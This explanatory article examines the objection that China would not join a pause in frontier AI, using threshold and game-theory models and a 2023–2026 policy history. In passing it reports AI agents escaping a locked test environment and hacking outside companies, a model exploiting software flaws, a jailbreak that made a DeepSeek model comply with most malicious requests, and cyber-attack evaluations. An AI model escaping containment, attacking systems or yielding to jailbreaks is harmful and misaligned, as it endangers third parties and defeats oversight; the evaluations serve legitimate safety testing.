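# The objection that China would not join a pause in frontier AI development

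## The objection and the ideas needed to assess it

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners in Western countries have called for a pause in developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They want more time to work on making these systems safe. Opponents have repeatedly answered that China would keep building them. This is the participation objection, the argument that a country should not adopt a pause because a necessary party, here China, would not take part. Someone who raises it may well support a pause that everyone observed.

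Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took roughly that position in a post on the social network X on 6 December 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, "but if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes". He thought the chances "very low" and added that "we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post.

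*Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, uses the words "very low" to describe the chance of China joining. In the post, Amodei used them to describe the chance of a global pause coming about at all, and he was most doubtful about "keeping it in place for an extended period of time". That doubt could apply to any signatory, including the United States.

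### Pause and pacing, unilateral and conditional

A pause is a halt to training or developing AI above a stated level of capability or computing power. Pacing means slowing capability improvements while development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align their models (roughly, make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. According to The Express Tribune, Anthropic's own slowdown includes a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build successors.

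The participation objection is weaker against pacing than against a pause. If the best US models are some months ahead of the best Chinese ones, US developers can use part of that lead to take precautions and still stay ahead. A pause with no end date would eventually use up any lead if China did not join.

A unilateral pause is one that a country or its allies would keep whatever China did. A conditional pause takes effect only if specified other countries, in this case China, pause too. Amodei rejects a unilateral pause and accepts a conditional one. A month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, does not apply if China stops too.

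Most people who want to halt AI also want the halt to be mutual, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The post quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which it treats as the most extreme organisation of this kind. PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. It argues that China should want such a treaty if other nations' compliance is guaranteed and enforcement is strong enough. So the campaigners and Amodei agree on more than one might expect, but their forecasts about China differ.

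### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. If the West paused, China would keep building.
2. A pause without China would do no good, or would do harm.
3. China would not join a joint pause, or would not keep one that it had joined.
4. Therefore the West should not pause.

The claims that China would keep building frontier AI and that a pause without China would fail are objections only to a unilateral pause. Someone who proposes a treaty that includes China can accept both. The argument against a treaty depends entirely on the claim that China would not join or would not comply.

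Even that claim does not quite establish the conclusion. An offer to pause if China pauses binds nobody until China accepts, so a low chance of acceptance is a poor reason not to make the offer. Amodei's "we should try" fits this reasoning. Anyone who wants to rule out the offer as well needs a further argument, such as that the negotiation itself would slow the West down or that China would sign in bad faith and profit from it.

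There are also three different forecasts inside the phrase "China won't", and people often run them together:

- China will not follow a Western example. It would see the West stop and carry on.
- China will not sign a joint agreement, even one that bound the West equally.
- China will not comply with an agreement that it has signed.

A government that sees no reason to pause when its rival pauses unconditionally may still agree to pause in exchange, because it could then lose the rival's pause by continuing. It may also sign an agreement and cheat, or sign nothing and slow down for its own reasons. In a passage quoted by International Business Times, Amodei predicts that China will slow itself "a bit" because AI is a political threat to the Chinese Communist Party.

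Forecasts of whether China would follow another country's example, sign an agreement, or comply with one each need their own evidence. Whether it would follow an example depends on how its leaders see the danger when nobody is pressing them. Whether it would sign also depends on the terms, including what the West offers. Whether it would comply depends on its incentives and on verification, the ways in which each party can check that the others are keeping an agreement. If a Chinese official dismisses a Western call for a pause, that is some evidence about whether China would follow or sign, but almost none about whether it would comply.

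### Participation thresholds

The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey helmets as an example of people waiting for one another to act. After a stick injured a Boston Bruins player's brain, one professional told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He said that if the league required helmets, all the players would wear them and nobody would mind. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) starts from this story and develops a general account of either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on what others choose. He returned to the example in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. According to a column about the book in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Their refusal to go first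 is therefore very weak evidence about whether they want the rule.

Schelling then asked how many people must restrain themselves for restraint to benefit them, even if others carry on as before. He called this number *k*, the minimum size of a viable coalition. The effect of outsiders depends on the activity. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to spread the cost, no matter how many others use it for free. But in whaling, the number outside the agreement matters, because if enough crews hunt without limit, the crews that hold back gain nothing, however many they are.

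A harbour falls between the two. Suppose it clogs when more than 40 vessels are out at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to sail a third of the time, they put out 30 vessels at a time and the other 10 owners put out 10, which just reaches the limit. With 120 owners, all of them have to take part, because a single owner who stays out would push the total above 40.

People who raise the participation objection treat frontier AI like whaling with one very large crew outside the agreement. The comparison fits some dangers better than others. It fits the fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, because that danger depends on what happens outside the pause. It fits less well the fear of accidents in a developer's own systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes an incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody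 had asked them to attack. A developer that pauses removes its own share of that danger whether or not China also pauses. The size of the coalition that can benefit without China therefore depends on the danger being considered, and people who agree about whether China would join can still disagree about the value of a pause without it.

Schelling kept his model simple by giving everybody the same payoffs. The sociologist Mark Granovetter let payoffs vary from person to person in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must do a thing before that person will do it too, which is the point at which the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

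Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the crowds differ by one person. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

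Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by round t. Then r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. The average threshold is a poor guide to where that happens. Granovetter modelled a group of 100 people whose thresholds followed a normal distribution with a mean of 25, and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumped from about six to nearly 100.

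The same arithmetic applies to a pause. Suppose four US developers would each pause once 0, 1, 2 and 3 others respectively had done so. The first pauses, then the second, and so on until all four have paused. But if the second developer will instead pause only when China does, the first still pauses and the other two do not, because they are waiting for two and three others and only one has paused. An observer would see three companies refusing to pause and might conclude that all three opposed it, although two of them would have paused if the second developer had.

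The altered developer will stop only if China does, while the others' thresholds are numbers. Granovetter allowed for something close to this by letting some people's choices weigh more than others'. In one of his examples, 48 of the 100 people in a crowd have rioted. A person with a threshold of 50% knows 20 of the crowd, 15 of them rioters, and counts each friend twice. He therefore perceives the share of rioters as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Similarly, a company that gives China enough weight will not stop while China continues, however many of its American rivals stop.

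Thresholds also depend on the act. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, a threshold of 0. Amodei's threshold for a pause includes China's participation.

The outcome is worse if China also has a threshold. Suppose China would join once two US developers have paused, while the altered developer is waiting for China. After the first company pauses, China and the altered developer each wait for the other, so no one else pauses, even though every party would pause if enough of the others did.

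Granovetter's model has limits that matter for China. He assumed that people know what others have done, but a government deciding whether to pause may not know what its rival is training in secret. In the simplest version, nobody who has joined ever leaves, so that version does not cover the forecast that China would sign and then cheat. Granovetter also took thresholds as given, because he wanted to explain the results of people's preferences rather than their origins.

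### The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma

When two parties are waiting for each other to act, each must decide how sure it needs to be that the other will act before it does so itself. Suppose two governments can each pause or race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both pause, 0 if it pauses alone, 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Only the relative sizes of these payoffs matter.

A government does better to pause if it expects the other to pause (4 against 3), and to race if it expects the other to race (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *p* be the chance that the other side pauses. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only when 4p exceeds 2 + p, which means p must be greater than two thirds.

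So a government may prefer a joint pause, think it slightly more likely than not that the other side will pause, and still be right to race. The two stable outcomes are that both sides pause or both race, and Schelling described how people get stuck in the worse outcome, with "everyone waiting for the others to switch". Predicting that the other side will race can therefore help cause it to race.

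The premise that a pause without China would do no good, or would do harm, is a claim about the payoff from pausing alone, and the two-thirds figure depends on that payoff. If pausing alone is a disaster, worth −4, a government needs to be more than six-sevenths sure that the other side will pause. If pausing alone is only useless, it is worth 2, the same as when both sides race. Pausing is then worth 2 + 2p and racing 2 + p, where p is the probability that the other side pauses, so pausing is better whenever p is above zero. In an assurance game, then, the claim that a lone pause would do no good is too weak to support the conclusion that the West should not pause. The objection needs the claim that it would do harm, though the benefits of AI that a pausing country gives up could count towards that harm.

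If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the payoff for pausing alone returns to 0, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whether the other side pauses (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0), so it is better for every value of p. Even a government that was certain the other side would pause would race. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing.

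Schelling showed that the choice facing two equally large blocs can take four forms, including these two. The other two arise when pausing alone is worth more than a joint race. Throughout the table, a joint pause is worth 4 and a joint race is worth 2.

| Racing alone | Pausing alone | Best choice if the other side pauses | Best choice if the other side races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Pause | Race | Assurance game |
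| 5 | 0 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | Pause | Pause | Pausing always pays |
| 5 | 3 | Race | Pause | Chicken |

A government that feared its own AI systems more than its rival's would be in the third row and would pause whatever the rival did. In chicken, each side wants to be the only one racing, but thinks two reckless programmes are worse than one and would give way to a rival it could not stop. A Western pause would therefore lead China to race, but the West would still prefer pausing alone to both sides racing. The participation objection is strongest in the top two rows.

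If the United States and China are in an assurance game, each would rather share a pause than be the only country building frontier AI. That is a strong assumption about two rivals, and it has to hold for both. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather be the only one building. The forecast that China would not join could be correct in either game, but the remedies differ. In the assurance game, convincing each side that the other means to pause may be enough, since neither has a reason to leave once both have stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even when the other is honest, so in Schelling's account the parties need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each one's choice conditional on the other's.

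A conditional pause is an arrangement of this last kind. Suppose that each government will stop only if the other does, and that Amodei's "very low" chance is one in twenty. With the payoffs of the assurance game, pausing outright is worth 0.2 and racing 2.05. A conditional offer is worth 4 if China accepts and 2 if it does not, for an average of 2.1, compared with 2 for making no offer. The gain is small, but the offer carries no risk of pausing alone, as long as China complies if it accepts.

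Even if China is ready to sign an agreement, it might not comply. Let *c* be the chance that it does. A Western government that intends to keep its own word gets 4 if China complies and 0 if China cheats, so its expected payoff from signing is 4c. Without an agreement it gets 2, so it should sign if c is greater than one half. If inspectors would catch a breach early enough for the betrayed side to get 1 instead of 0, it should sign if c is greater than one third. Good verification can therefore make an agreement worth signing even for people who trust China no more than before.

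All these calculations treat each country as a single player. Schelling's blocs could speak for their members or discipline them. The US government would need similar power over several competing companies, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination among them are legally difficult without government support. The calculations also give both countries the same payoffs, which is doubtful when one of them is ahead. A pause that froze the United States in the lead might suit it far better than China. If racing alone is worth 5 to China and 3 to the United States, China races whatever the United States does, and the United States does better to race as well, even though it would prefer a joint pause. Schelling counted nine distinct games for blocs of unequal size, five of them lopsided like this one.

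The payoffs can also change. In a footnote on people who would go armed only if others did, Schelling asked what would follow if the individuals were nations and the weapons nuclear. He remarked that reliable checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons. Beliefs about danger can change the payoffs too. A Chinese leadership that came to think it might lose control of its own most advanced systems would put a lower value on racing alone. If that value fell from 5 to 3, the game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

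## How the objection was used from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading lab did. Amodei later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense" at the time, for reasons unrelated to China. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

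He gave this reason three and a half years later, in an essay meant to explain why a slowdown had become worthwhile, so it is weak evidence of what the labs thought in 2023. He was certainly thinking about China by 2024, when his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. This description comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of how American companies have used the argument about China.

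### An argument older than the pause proposals

American technology executives warned of Chinese competition in AI before anyone had proposed a pause. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

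Opponents of safety rules took up the argument in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them, which is neither a pause nor pacing. On a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

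On the day he took office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", which is a plain statement of the participation objection. Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order, but Trump could hardly have been reacting to a model that came out that day.

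A group that Meta funds ran advertisements about the race with China while its chief executive argued against "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

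If people also raise the China objection against safety tests, state laws and copyright, its use against a pause is weak evidence of why a particular speaker opposes pausing. People who share the fear of China also disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exporting chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Something other than the forecast about China must explain this difference, and commercial interest is an obvious candidate.

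None of this makes the forecast false, and Transformer acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it. The article is a critic's collection of cases in which the argument appeared. It is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but much weaker evidence that it changed any legislator's vote.

### The proposals of 2026

By 2026 AI companies were among those asking for restraint. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The disclosure pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's,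 according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026).

So an administration whose stated aim was to beat China restricted sales of American models without any promise from China. It did not restrict development, so the measure fell far short of a pause. Still, fear of China did not rule out every American restraint once officials faced a particular danger.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped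 a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, an incident Amodei would later cite.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

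The employees urged the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

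This wording largely avoids the participation objection, because the effort was to be international from the start and having a tool commits nobody to using it. Sceptics had to find other grounds. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* asked what "pacing" meant and whether the case for it was sound. It divided that case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. Someone who doubts any of these has a reason to reject pacing regardless of what China does.

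The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the request with a long list of recommendations that combined preparing to slow down with staying ahead. It advised the government to use its official AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also advised Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America.

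In *Pacing consensus*, published on 6 September, Sloan (2026) quoted Pachocki as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until companies had common safety standards. Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Sloan thought this coordination was "going to be a challenge".

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026, proposes a plan with three steps. In the first, "embedded evaluators", each frontier company would give an outside team access much like an employee's, so that the team could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In the second, "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, "global coordination", democratic governments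 would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible.

Anthropic took on the evaluators immediately. The plan does not require the first two steps to wait for China, and Amodei said that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He also promised that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the US lead, which answered the participation objection in advance. Keeping that lead limits the slowdown, however. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes from the essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

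The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had disagreed two days earlier. Altman also said that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that the company had discussed pausing tests.

President Trump replied on Sunday, telling reporters in Ireland, "We're leading China in AI", and "whoever wins AI, wins". He said that there could be guardrails, but that the dire warnings were exaggerated and came from unnamed "negative forces". MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported his remarks and two other replies from the same day.

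Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, responded to Amodei's proposal by saying on CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". Amodei had proposed pacing, a weaker measure than a moratorium. Johnson also applied the objection to regulation in general, saying that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

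The other was from Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. In January 2025 he had attacked a regulation because China was not bound by it. Now he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He attributed their motives partly to fear of lawsuits, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could owe enormous sums. In the remarks that MPR News quotes, he did not mention China. He was probably calling their bluff, and a company slowing itself differs from a government slowing everyone. Even so, it is odd for someone who thinks slowing down would let China win the race to encourage two of the leading American companies to do it.

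Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position is publicly known mostly from short remarks. Bauschard quotes Amodei as agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had called for more international cooperation on regulating AI, Bessent wrote on X that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Both remarks are about which country should lead, and neither rejects a joint pause. Amodei could accept the first and still propose slowing down.

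Commentators made the objection more bluntly. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a different criticism. He agreed that a race among companies for customers and investors was likely to produce the worst outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race. The company was preparing to list its shares, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Karpf did not think the industry should regulate itself.

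The September argument ended in a voluntary agreement. On 29 September company leaders met Trump at the White House and signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", committing to strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. Describing the accord to the press that day, Johnson spoke of balancing the benefits of the technology, the safety of the products and "the necessity of maintaining our edge over China" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. There were still no common limits on the rate of progress, the core of his second step.

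### Slowing down without China

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

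Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic called the wait an experiment. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

Altman was moving in the same direction. According to an International Business Times headline in early December, he predicted that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and backed limits on what AI can do.

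How much do Anthropic's steps slow anything down? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran them through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. These are his median estimates of how far each step would push back two milestones:

| Step | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, set by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
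| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He gives a figure of two or three days for how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic put off one training run and did not stop the research around it. These figures come from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

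The steps also seem small compared with the speedup that Amodei himself described. He wrote in his September essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If the pace had doubled, for example, a year in which all work stopped for six weeks would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. The 14-day wait does at least target the cause he named.

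Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They had dipped below their listing price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits Lifland's estimate that the slowdown was slight.

Amodei dealt with China briefly in the same essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he replied that the United States has other ways to slow China down, that worries about China have to be balanced against safety, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed three bills in Congress, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

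In his post of 6 December, he turned this into a forecast. International Business Times quotes him as saying that the realistic course is for democracies to pace themselves under strong regulation while export controls, better security at the labs and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) hold China back. There would also be some negotiated restraint, such as incident hotlines. Most of the slowing would not depend on China's cooperation, though it would help.

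Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. But he thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume no faster than it has to if negotiations fail.

### What stalled the coalitions

A speaker who cites China may have other reasons too. For each of the main cases, the table gives a judgment on whether the obstacle would have remained if China had credibly agreed to take part.

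| Proposal | Reasons that opponents or doubters gave | Would China's agreement have removed the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | Nothing useful to do with the time (Amodei, in hindsight) | No |
| Safety testing in California, 2024 | China would take the lead (campaigners); the bill picked out models by size and cost (Newsom) | Not Newsom's objection |
| Tools for pacing, July 2026 | Doubts about the meaning and the case (Noahpinion) | No |
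| Common limits for US companies, September 2026 | Legal difficulty (Amodei); the race with China (Johnson); exaggerated dangers (Trump) | Johnson's objection only |
| Pause by the whole US industry, December 2026 | China would not be pausing (Amodei) | Yes, by his own account |

In September, several AI company leaders endorsed a plan built around limits that would bind only democracies. One would expect them to reject such limits if fear of China had been what kept them from slowing down. But they would not slow down much on their own, which is how companies behave when their main worry is domestic competition. Amodei also measured his six-week delay against American rivals. Lotz reports that he called it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

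This evidence is limited. Agreeing with an essay commits a chief executive to little, and Amodei's plan promised to keep the US lead, so even one who feared China could easily support it. Profit can also be a reason to support regulation, since a company in front may gain from rules that hold its rivals where they are, which is part of Karpf's suspicion. But Altman's offer to delay his company's listing went against its immediate financial interest. By early December, International Business Times had run a headline about OpenAI telling its staff to embrace pressure from Wall Street before a 2027 listing.

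Antitrust law is a separate obstacle that would exist even if China had no AI industry. Rival companies that agree to hold back a product risk breaking the law, and staff at frontier labs have worried that even cooperation on safety could draw regulators' attention. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of coordination the law allows. The uncertainty may deter companies even if the fear is unfounded. Antitrust law stood in the way of some of the coordination in Amodei's plan, so the September coalition needed Washington's help. Sacks's "go ahead" did not address this, because a company can slow down alone without permission but may need it to agree on a slowdown with its competitors.

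The China argument therefore mattered most in the government, which had the power to legislate, but other reasons also played a part there. On 29 September, Johnson said Congress had still not legislated because consensus had been "elusive", both in Congress and in the industry, and because the technology changed so fast that much of the work from 2024 was already obsolete. A House task force and a Senate working group had both produced principles in 2024, but neither led to a law. Johnson mentioned China as something to weigh in any policy.

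Trump's reply is harder to classify. He said he wanted to stay ahead of China, but that aim doesn't rule out a joint pause, since freezing both countries in place would have kept the United States ahead. His view that the warnings were exaggerated is a stronger reason for him to reject one, because a president who sees little danger has little reason to stop, even if China stops too. The twenty days in June suggest that the administration's view of the danger could change its behaviour while its view of China stayed the same.

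China's role is easiest to isolate in Amodei's case. In his December post, he rejected a pause by the US industry alone but accepted a verifiable global pause that included China. An industry-wide pause would bind his American competitors too, and the law could hardly block a pause arranged by the government. The global pause differs mainly in including other countries, and their inclusion changes his answer from no to yes. The Express Tribune reports that he thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety.

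Six days before that post, though, he had given two reasons against pausing besides the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first: the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Both reasons would still apply if China joined a pause. Either he is willing to set them aside for a global pause, or he was responding to a proposal he did not expect anyone to make to him.

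## Whether a pause without China would do harm

If Amodei is right that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, a pause without China becomes harmful once the lead runs out. How long the United States could pause without doing harm then depends on the size of the lead and how quickly China would close it. Whether a longer pause would matter depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be.

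In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and, if they escaped those risks, could use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the case at more length. The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects that any state controlling a new model could field the model's new abilities within weeks. Its main example is its own model, Claude Mythos. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that repression, which has always needed large numbers of human enforcers, may soon need far fewer.

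The paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. Many Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards. Anthropic adds that a close race would push American companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate.

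Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter controls on them, so its military forecasts deserve some caution. The jailbreak results are more reliable because a government body produced them. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, partly supports the military worry. It reports that Chinese models can already help with intelligence analysis and planning operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have so far prevented wide military use, which fits poorly with Anthropic's forecast of "weeks".

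### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index, using a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. It also uses the index to compare open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, with closed ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

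The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance and included some that it has not made public. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on cyber tasks. Stanford University's annual AI Index compares the scores of each country's best model, according to Business Today (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) worked out how far behind Kimi K3 was when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026.

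| Measurer | Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 through most of 2025) |
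| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4 to 6 months |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Best US and best Chinese model | 2.7% in score |

Much of the spread in estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can aim their training at public tests, so eight months is probably the better estimate for V4 Pro.

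The Artificial Analysis index is weighted mostly toward agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 looks much weaker on skills that matter for the military argument. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into small, badly defended businesses.

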